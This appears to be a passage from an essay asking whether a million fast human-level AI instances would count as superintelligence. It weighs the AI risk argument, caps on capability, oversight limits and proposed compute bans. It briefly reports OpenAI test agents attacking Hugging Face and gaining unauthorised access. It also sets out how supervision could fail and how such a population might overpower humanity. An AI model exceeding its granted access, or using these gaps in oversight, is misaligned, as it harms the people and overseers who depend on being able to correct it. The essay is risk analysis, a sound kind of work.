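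Large companies are a useful test of this way of counting because they already combine thousands of minds. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations, including their computer systems, already are intelligences, since economists model them as having preferences and they are powerful at getting what they want. It reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, objected that organizations were less versatile than human beings. The standard population wouldn't have this weakness, since every member could do any intellectual job that a person can.

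Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that companies are strongly superhuman at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing's best airliner is probably far better than any that a single Boeing engineer could design. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing airplanes, and that companies often seem to be worse strategists than their own chief executives.

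He describes a stricter test in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is "instrumentally efficient" if no human could ever find a better way to achieve its goals. A very strong chess program is like this within chess, so if it makes a move that looks wrong to you, you should conclude that you have misjudged the position. An instrumentally efficient agent would be like this in every domain. Companies regularly fail this test, because outsiders and even their own employees can often see a better strategy.

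The standard population would do better than a company, since nobody outside is smarter than its members, and each can think about a decision for 50 times as long. It would probably still fail, because the instances share blind spots, and someone who thinks differently might notice what they had all missed, as Kellin Pelrine did when he beat a superhuman program at Go.

Yudkowsky also lists advantages that a superintelligent AI might have over a company. It could think much faster than people, run closely coordinated copies of itself, work as one big brain instead of many small ones exchanging messages, and improve its own algorithms. The standard population has the speed and the copies, though it is less certain how well the copies would coordinate. It is not one big brain, but it could at least try to improve its algorithms.

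Members of such a population may also have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's employees. In Arbital's example, a company assassinates a rival's chief executive, but the employees who took the greatest legal risks don't get all of the benefits. This is one reason companies seldom pursue their interests by any means available. An instance that cared only about the population's goals wouldn't have that reason to hold back. So even if Yudkowsky is right that companies aren't superintelligences, several of his reasons don't apply to a million fast copies.

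### The best human or humanity

If a system only had to outdo the best individual at most kinds of intellectual work, a large university might qualify. Humanity as a whole certainly would, and would have for thousands of years, since it can do everything its cleverest member can do and much more. Most people would conclude that the standard is too low. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* explains that companies come closest to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but that he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

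Comparing the AI with all of humanity seems too demanding. Eight billion people who never slept would do 160 times as much thinking as the standard population. But very little human thinking goes into physics, for example, and few people are good at it. The standard population could put a million physicists on one problem, each as good as the best alive.

Whether a single machine counts as superintelligent can depend on whether it is compared with one person or with all of humanity. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagined combining all the specialized AI programs of the time into one agent. He argued that, averaged over all possible problems, this agent would outperform any individual person, but perhaps not humanity considered as a single agent.

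Genewein and colleagues choose an intermediate standard, and tens of thousands of experts seems about right. A group that size is larger than most research fields but doesn't include everyone. However, their experts are better organized than people usually are. Humanity has no way to decide to put its best 50,000 experts on one problem for ten years, and it is hardly an agent in List and Pettit's sense. Single countries have sometimes managed something similar, as the United States did with the Apollo program. A population of AIs could therefore fail the DeepMind test and still outperform humanity as it actually behaves.

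*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also requires a superintelligence to surpass groups of experts, but it compares them under identical constraints, including a cap on cost. At 2025 efficiency, the standard population needs about 10 million chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $175 billion a year, enough to hire 700,000 experts at $250,000 each. The population would still do far more thinking than those experts, but its advantage in numbers would nearly disappear. The scale also requires sustained self-improvement, so a population that chose to stay at human level would never qualify, however large.

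### Whether deadlines count

One mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person does a million years of thinking in a calendar year, and so do a million equally clever minds at normal speed. The million minds are like a large city full of professors, which would be remarkable but falls far short of Bostrom's MegaEarth. The single mind gets through a century of thought in 53 minutes, and Bostrom would call it a superintelligence. But the Legg–Hutter measure gives it the same score as an ordinary person who thinks in the same way, provided the person has as much time as they need.

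There is a case for both verdicts. An extra hour in an exam may improve a student's grade without making the student any cleverer, which suggests that time isn't part of intelligence. But a mind that could do a mathematician's life's work in a morning seems to be more than human-level.

Human lifespans make it harder to ignore time. Yampolskiy suggests that we could show people can't learn a task by estimating that it would take them more than 120 years. By this reasoning, no human could master a subject that took 1,000 years to learn, but an instance running at 50 times human speed could master it in 20. The instance would then fit Yampolskiy's summary of quality superintelligence, which is the ability to do something that no person can. In practice, people divide such subjects among specialists and pass the results on to their successors, so the limit of a human lifespan matters only where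 one mind has to hold the whole subject. An instance might also run out of memory long before it completed the equivalent of 1,000 years of study.

Yampolskiy then argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms. But he uses "AGI" to mean a system that can learn anything that is learnable. He calls AI with only human abilities "human-level AI", so his conclusion doesn't apply to the standard population.

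Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers how a society of ever-faster digital minds would look to people outside it. For a while, outsiders could record what the minds did and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. He doubts that outsiders would still recognize the activity as intelligence once the minds became fast enough. Minds running at a steady 50 times human speed would stay comprehensible, but a person would need 50 years to follow everything that a single instance thought in one year.

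Deadlines should therefore count when we assess what a system can accomplish in limited time, but not how good its thinking is. If a rival firm's AI produces in a week a design that would have taken your engineers a year, the rival will have the patent before your engineers finish, even if the AI is no cleverer than they are.

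## What the risk argument needs and what a human-level cap limits

Whether we call a million fast instances a superintelligence doesn't affect what they can do or whether the risk argument succeeds. The argument succeeds if its four premises are true of the AI that people build. But the premises don't all require the same kind of AI, so we should ask how much speed, number or quality each one requires.

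### What each premise needs

Premise 1, that people build the AI in question, is easier to accept if the AI needs a lower quality of intelligence, because copying a model is much easier than improving one.

Premise 4, that AI could overpower humanity, may need only speed and numbers, as Karnofsky argued, provided that the copies act together. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the argument in order to criticize it, says that AI might win quickly, either because it is exceptionally intelligent or because some very destructive ideas are within reach of minds "only mildly beyond our own". AI might also win slowly, by accumulating power and resources. The slow route seems to need quality least, since a large, fast workforce can accumulate wealth even if none of its members is a genius.

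Premise 2, that the AI's aims differ from what people want, doesn't require much capability, since even a very simple program can pursue the wrong goal. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the danger grows with capability because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They mention a (probably mythical) factory whose managers had to meet a quota for the number of nails, so it produced a huge number of tiny, useless ones. An AI that is better at hitting a target is also more likely to hit it in a way that nobody wanted.

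Bengio and colleagues attribute much of this to the computing power used to search for plans. If they are right, having more systems or faster ones can make the problem worse even when their quality stays the same. Suppose one plan in 10,000 meets the stated target by ruining what people cared about. Someone who considers 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one like that. A population that considers a million will find about 100, and may well rank them near the top.

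Premise 3 is that people fail to correct the AI, and one way they could fail is by having too much work to check. The standard population does more than 200 million working years of labor in a calendar year. If a reviewer could check work 20 times as fast as a person could produce it, checking everything would take about 11 million full-time reviewers. Checking one piece in a hundred would take 110,000. Speed also lets the AI think for longer before people respond. A supervisor who takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm gives each instance the equivalent of more than eight hours to think.

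Reviewers may also fail because a quality superintelligence's work is beyond their understanding. More staff and more time help with a backlog, but they may not help if no one on the staff can understand an idea. A computer can check a formal proof that no person can follow, but nothing similar exists for a plan to reorganize a country's power grid. A top-human-level instance would never produce work within a single field that the field's leading experts couldn't understand, though a plan that drew on six fields might need six of these experts to review it together. A cap on quality therefore makes supervision possible in principle, but it doesn't ensure that there are enough experts or time to do it.

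Developers also have to correct faults before they cause damage. They mostly find faults by testing, and a test is only useful if the tested system resembles the one people later rely on. Bengio and colleagues compare some safety methods to a cage built around a bear cub. The cage may hold the cub, but its builders have never seen an adult bear and may not know whether the cage would hold one.

Their analogy is about an AI that grows more capable, but a population of AIs can also become too powerful to contain by gaining members, even if no member changes. A developer who has tested 80 instances hasn't tested a million of them interacting. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reached milestones together that, in METR's judgment, none could have reached alone. Testers can, however, increase the number of instances gradually and stop at the first sign of trouble. Quality is harder to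 increase gradually, because developers don't know exactly how much better a new model will be until they have trained it.

Speed shortens the time for correction. If a fault would take five years of an instance's own time to become a disaster, people would have about five weeks to notice and correct it.

### A dilemma for the capped version

The capped version of the argument was meant to persuade people who find superintelligence far-fetched. A critic can object that it doesn't avoid the idea. If the standard population counts as superintelligent, the capped version assumes superintelligence, and anyone who dismisses superintelligence can dismiss the population too. If the population doesn't count, a catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, and defenders of the argument have been wrong to emphasize it so much.

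One reply is that the dispute is only verbal. Some people find superintelligence far-fetched because they doubt that any mind could be much better than Einstein's. A population of a million human-level AIs contains no such mind, so calling the population superintelligent doesn't give them a reason to find it far-fetched. They would need a different reason to dismiss it, such as the cost of the chips or the difficulty of getting a million instances to cooperate.

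I think this answers the first half of the dilemma well. The second half is not a problem for the capped version, since its defenders already believe that catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence. But the dilemma can't show that they are right, because the population might neither qualify as superintelligent nor overpower anyone.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives another reason not to care too much about the word "superintelligence". It treats control as a matter of degree, and argues that people and groups can lose some of it to AI far below that level, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. That is quite plausible, but the risk argument is that nearly all of humanity could lose its power for good, which is a much greater loss.

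The dispute isn't entirely verbal, though, because people trying to prevent a disaster might find one form of superintelligence harder to detect than another. The standard population would be hard to hide. At 2025 efficiency it would need about 10 million chips and 16 gigawatts of power, and someone would have to make the chips and build the power stations first. Nobody knows how much hardware a quality superintelligence would need. It might need even more, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so there is no obvious reason why a somewhat better mind would have to be enormous. If the improvement came from a better algorithm, there might be no new buildings to reveal it.

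The population would also be more predictable. Its members could think of only those plans that a human expert could also have thought of, so defenders could ask their own experts or AIs what they would try in its place. This would work less well against a much better mind. An ordinary chess player can predict that Kasparov will win, but not which moves he will make.

These differences would probably shrink. Better algorithms would let the same population run on fewer chips, and defenders who think at human speed would struggle to anticipate a population that does 50 years of planning each year. It might also use its indirect reach to build a better mind. For a few years, however, it could matter a lot in practice whether governments were looking for a huge number of chips or one unusually clever program.

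### What a cap could limit

People who say that AI will stop at "human level" could mean at least three things. They could mean that no instance will think better than the best humans, which is the limit on quality that the capped version assumes. They could also mean that no instance will think better or faster than people, or that all the AIs working together will never achieve more than some human group, such as a large company.

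The table shows what happens to some common objections to the superintelligence version under each kind of cap.

| Objection | Cap on quality | Cap on quality and speed | Cap on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mind can be far smarter than ours | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Humans may lead chimpanzees because of culture and numbers, not better brains | Backfires | Backfires | Irrelevant |
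| Even a brilliant mind has to wait for experiments | Works outside mathematics and software | Adds little, since the AIs are no faster than people | Not needed |
| People control the chips and factories | Works for now | Works for now | Works |
| AI might have harmless aims | Works equally well | Works equally well | Works equally well |

The objection about chimpanzees ends up supporting the risk argument. If culture and numbers made humans dominant, a large population of AIs that share what they know should worry us more.

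Limiting speed as well as quality would help. An operator could still use the same chips to run 50 million instances at an ordinary pace, but the instances would make slower progress on serial work, and supervisors could at least follow any one of them in real time. The case for danger would then depend heavily on how well the instances could cooperate.

A cap on the whole system would defeat the risk argument, because AIs that together could do no more than a large company couldn't overpower humanity. But this cap assumes that premise 4 is false. It also has to cover the combined ability of every AI that might join in, since a thousand systems that are each as capable as a company could together be much more capable than one company. Most reasons for expecting AI to level off near human ability apply only to single models. Someone who infers "AI will never be able to defeat us" from "no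 model will be smarter than Einstein" still has to show that speed and number add little.

### Imitation and artificial stupidity

Companies first train language models to predict text, nearly all of which people wrote. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why a model that learns by imitating people might still become more capable than they are. A model imitates almost everyone who has written anything, so it can combine knowledge that no single person has. It can use tools, including programs that search through far more possibilities than a person could, as AlphaGo did. It can carry out plans quickly. Millions of instances can exchange information and work together, and an AI might make more copies of itself because they would share its goals. Bengio and colleagues think copying alone might be enough for an imitator to surpass human capabilities.

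Tools and combined knowledge are reasons to doubt the cap on quality. The points about speed and copying could be true even if every instance stayed exactly at human level. Bengio and colleagues may overstate the advantage of communication between instances by calling it high-bandwidth, since present agents mostly write messages to each other. But their main conclusion still holds, because training a system to imitate humans doesn't limit how many copies of it can run.

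Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed restricting a machine's processing speed, memory and storage to human levels or below. They would add delays so that the machine took as long as a person to look at a picture or make a complicated decision. They also suggested giving it human biases. For example, the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks will take, might stop an AI from successfully planning a takeover.

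They had read Bostrom and saw that slow hardware would prevent only speed superintelligence. An AI with human speed could still be "qualitatively superintelligent", so their design depends on further limits in its software. They didn't propose any limit on the number of copies, however, and their own figures show why one would matter. They thought it unsafe to allow an AI more than 10 gigabytes of storage, and they gave the price of storage as five cents a gigabyte. Storing a copy of their AI would therefore cost 50 cents, and storing a million copies would cost $500,000. (Running them would cost a good deal more.)

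The biases might constrain a large group of copies more than the hardware limits would, because a million instances with the same bias can't easily correct each other. But the biases might not prevent the group from being dangerous, since people win wars despite the planning fallacy. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledged that it might be impossible to build a generally intelligent AI under such heavy restrictions. AI companies have since done the opposite, training models on far more text than any person has read and running them on some of the most powerful hardware ever made.

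### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to focus on intelligence. They think what matters is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate and our distant ancestors couldn't, though we differ little biologically. Narayanan and Kapoor would attribute our greater power to technology.

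They describe the worry about AI as having two steps, in which growing capabilities give AI more power and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, and consider it irrelevant whether they are humanlike or superhuman. But they think people can prevent the first step by refusing to give capable systems much power. Their methods include audits, continuous monitoring, automatic shutoffs and giving a program access only to what its job requires. They also expect organizations to try AI in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would switch it off and redesign it.

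On this view it hardly matters whether the standard population is superintelligent, because a million geniuses without money, machinery or access to anything important can't do much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that few real tasks need superhuman speed, and that people handle those few, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, by building narrow automated tools and staying in charge of the whole system.

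The point about reactors is reasonable for reaction times, but the standard population's main advantage is that it can fit decades of research into a year, and a narrow tool doesn't help anyone keep up with that. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would far outperform humans in relatively few real-world tasks, as it had in chess. It has since done so in proving theorems.

Their stronger argument is that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help, since whatever it can do becomes part of what they can do. This is true of a calculator, and it may have been true of Alpöge and Claude. But the argument assumes that the AI is helping. In a conflict with a population of AIs, people would gain from their own AIs only if those AIs took their side, so premise 2 still needs an answer.

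AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most detailed reply to the essay. The group agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, and accepts that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed unimpressive, but it expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. The reply illustrates the limits of controls with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security problems into those that involve the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and those that don't. A good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you if the Mossad is after you.

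The joke fits the standard population better than it fits the hostile superintelligence AI Futures Project uses it to describe. The Mossad's staff are human beings who think at ordinary human speed, though some are no doubt very clever. It is formidable because it has many employees and plenty of money, and can work on one target for years. If precautions that stop a lone criminal can fail against an organization of human-level minds, then capping quality protects us much less than capping the whole system would.

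The attack on Hugging Face raises a different problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. In a follow-up guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried out the attack, which shows that AI can get more access than anyone decided to give it. This one incident doesn't refute their whole approach, since it didn't lead to a global loss of control and companies can isolate test systems better.

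People might also hand over power willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person had to approve every decision an AI made, that person would either start approving decisions without checking them or lose out to less careful competitors. They expect the market to solve this problem because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. That works well for mistakes that quickly lose a business money. But businesses would see no reason to reject an AI that did excellent work for years and misbehaved only when the stakes were very high. AI Futures Project adds that how fast people hand over power will depend on the boldest users, not on hospitals and courts, which are unusually cautious.

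AI as Normal Technology answers that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. That is correct, since a population of AIs that tripled its efficiency still wouldn't own the building it runs in. But the AIs could earn money, persuade people or find flaws in software without improving their design. Outside limits would slow them down, and whether they stopped the AIs would depend on how carefully people maintained the limits.

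Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through further research. They contrast it with nuclear war, where they think more observation wouldn't resolve the uncertainty. AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that in early 2020 many people considered a Covid pandemic too speculative to prepare for. The reply is fair, because being unsure whether something is dangerous isn't a reason to treat it as safe.

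### Why the risk is low at present

Controls are less reassuring because they aren't the main thing currently keeping us safe. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

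Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. Even so, their judgment is a problem for anyone who expects controls to provide most of the protection against catastrophe, because it suggests that a cap on capability provides most of it now. That cap can't be "no smarter than the best humans", since AI has already passed that in parts of mathematics. The risk depends on whether the AIs together have all the abilities that a catastrophe would require.

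This kind of safety lasts only as long as the limits do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities involved in AI research were also getting harder to measure. If developers can't measure an ability, they may not notice when it stops being limited.

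### Would a ban on superintelligence cover the population?

How superintelligence is defined could matter a lot in court, even where it makes little difference to the risk. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". One top-human-level instance would not fit this description, because it only matches the best people. The standard population would probably fit if "all humans" means each human taken separately. If it means everyone together, there would be a good case that the population does not fit.

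A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, defines superintelligence as AI with abilities superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. By this definition, the population would qualify only if premise 4 were true of it. That is the right question, but inspectors could not safely answer it by experiment. In practice the treaty relies on counting hardware, and would put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. Each member of the standard population needs about ten H100s at 2025 efficiency, so a cluster big enough to run two members would be monitored.

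The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a lower bar for superintelligence. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a government testing program. To count as an "artificial superintelligence" under the bill, an AI has to match or exceed human performance in most fields, work independently for long periods, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that get around human control. A single instance at top human level, running at ordinary speed, could meet all of these conditions. The bill's definition is close to what many researchers mean by AGI.

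Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, avoids much of this difficulty by proposing to regulate AGI as well as superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. Developers of such systems would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. These rules would cover every member of the standard population that could act independently. Aguirre also remarks that we don't need a server farm with a million digital geniuses, because we already have millions of human ones.

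He also proposes hard limits on computing. Producing an AI model's output could take no more than 10^27 operations, including training, and no model could run at more than 10^20 operations per second. The limit on total computing mainly restricts quality, because it limits how much a model can be trained. Training Grok 4 used about half of that total. A company could stay within the limit and still make as many copies of its model as it liked.

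The limit on operations per second could restrict the population, but only if regulators treated all the instances as one system. By Aguirre's conversion, a thousand H100s running models perform roughly 10^18 operations per second, so his limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. The standard population needs 10 million, which is 100 times the limit. If regulators counted each instance separately, each would use about a ten-thousandth of the limit, and the whole population would be legal.

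He describes features of AI chips that could enforce finer rules. Manufacturers could build in a maximum speed for running a model, which would limit how fast each instance thinks. They could also give each chip a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit cluster size. If each batch of computing needed a separate license, a regulator could switch a model off by withholding the next license.

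Aguirre calls computing limits a somewhat blunt tool and doubts that they would prevent dangerous AGI unless they were quite low. He expects they would need adjusting as algorithms improved. If models keep becoming three times as efficient to run each year, the standard population would fit under his limit in a little over four years, even if regulators counted it as a single system. To keep it over the limit after that, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.
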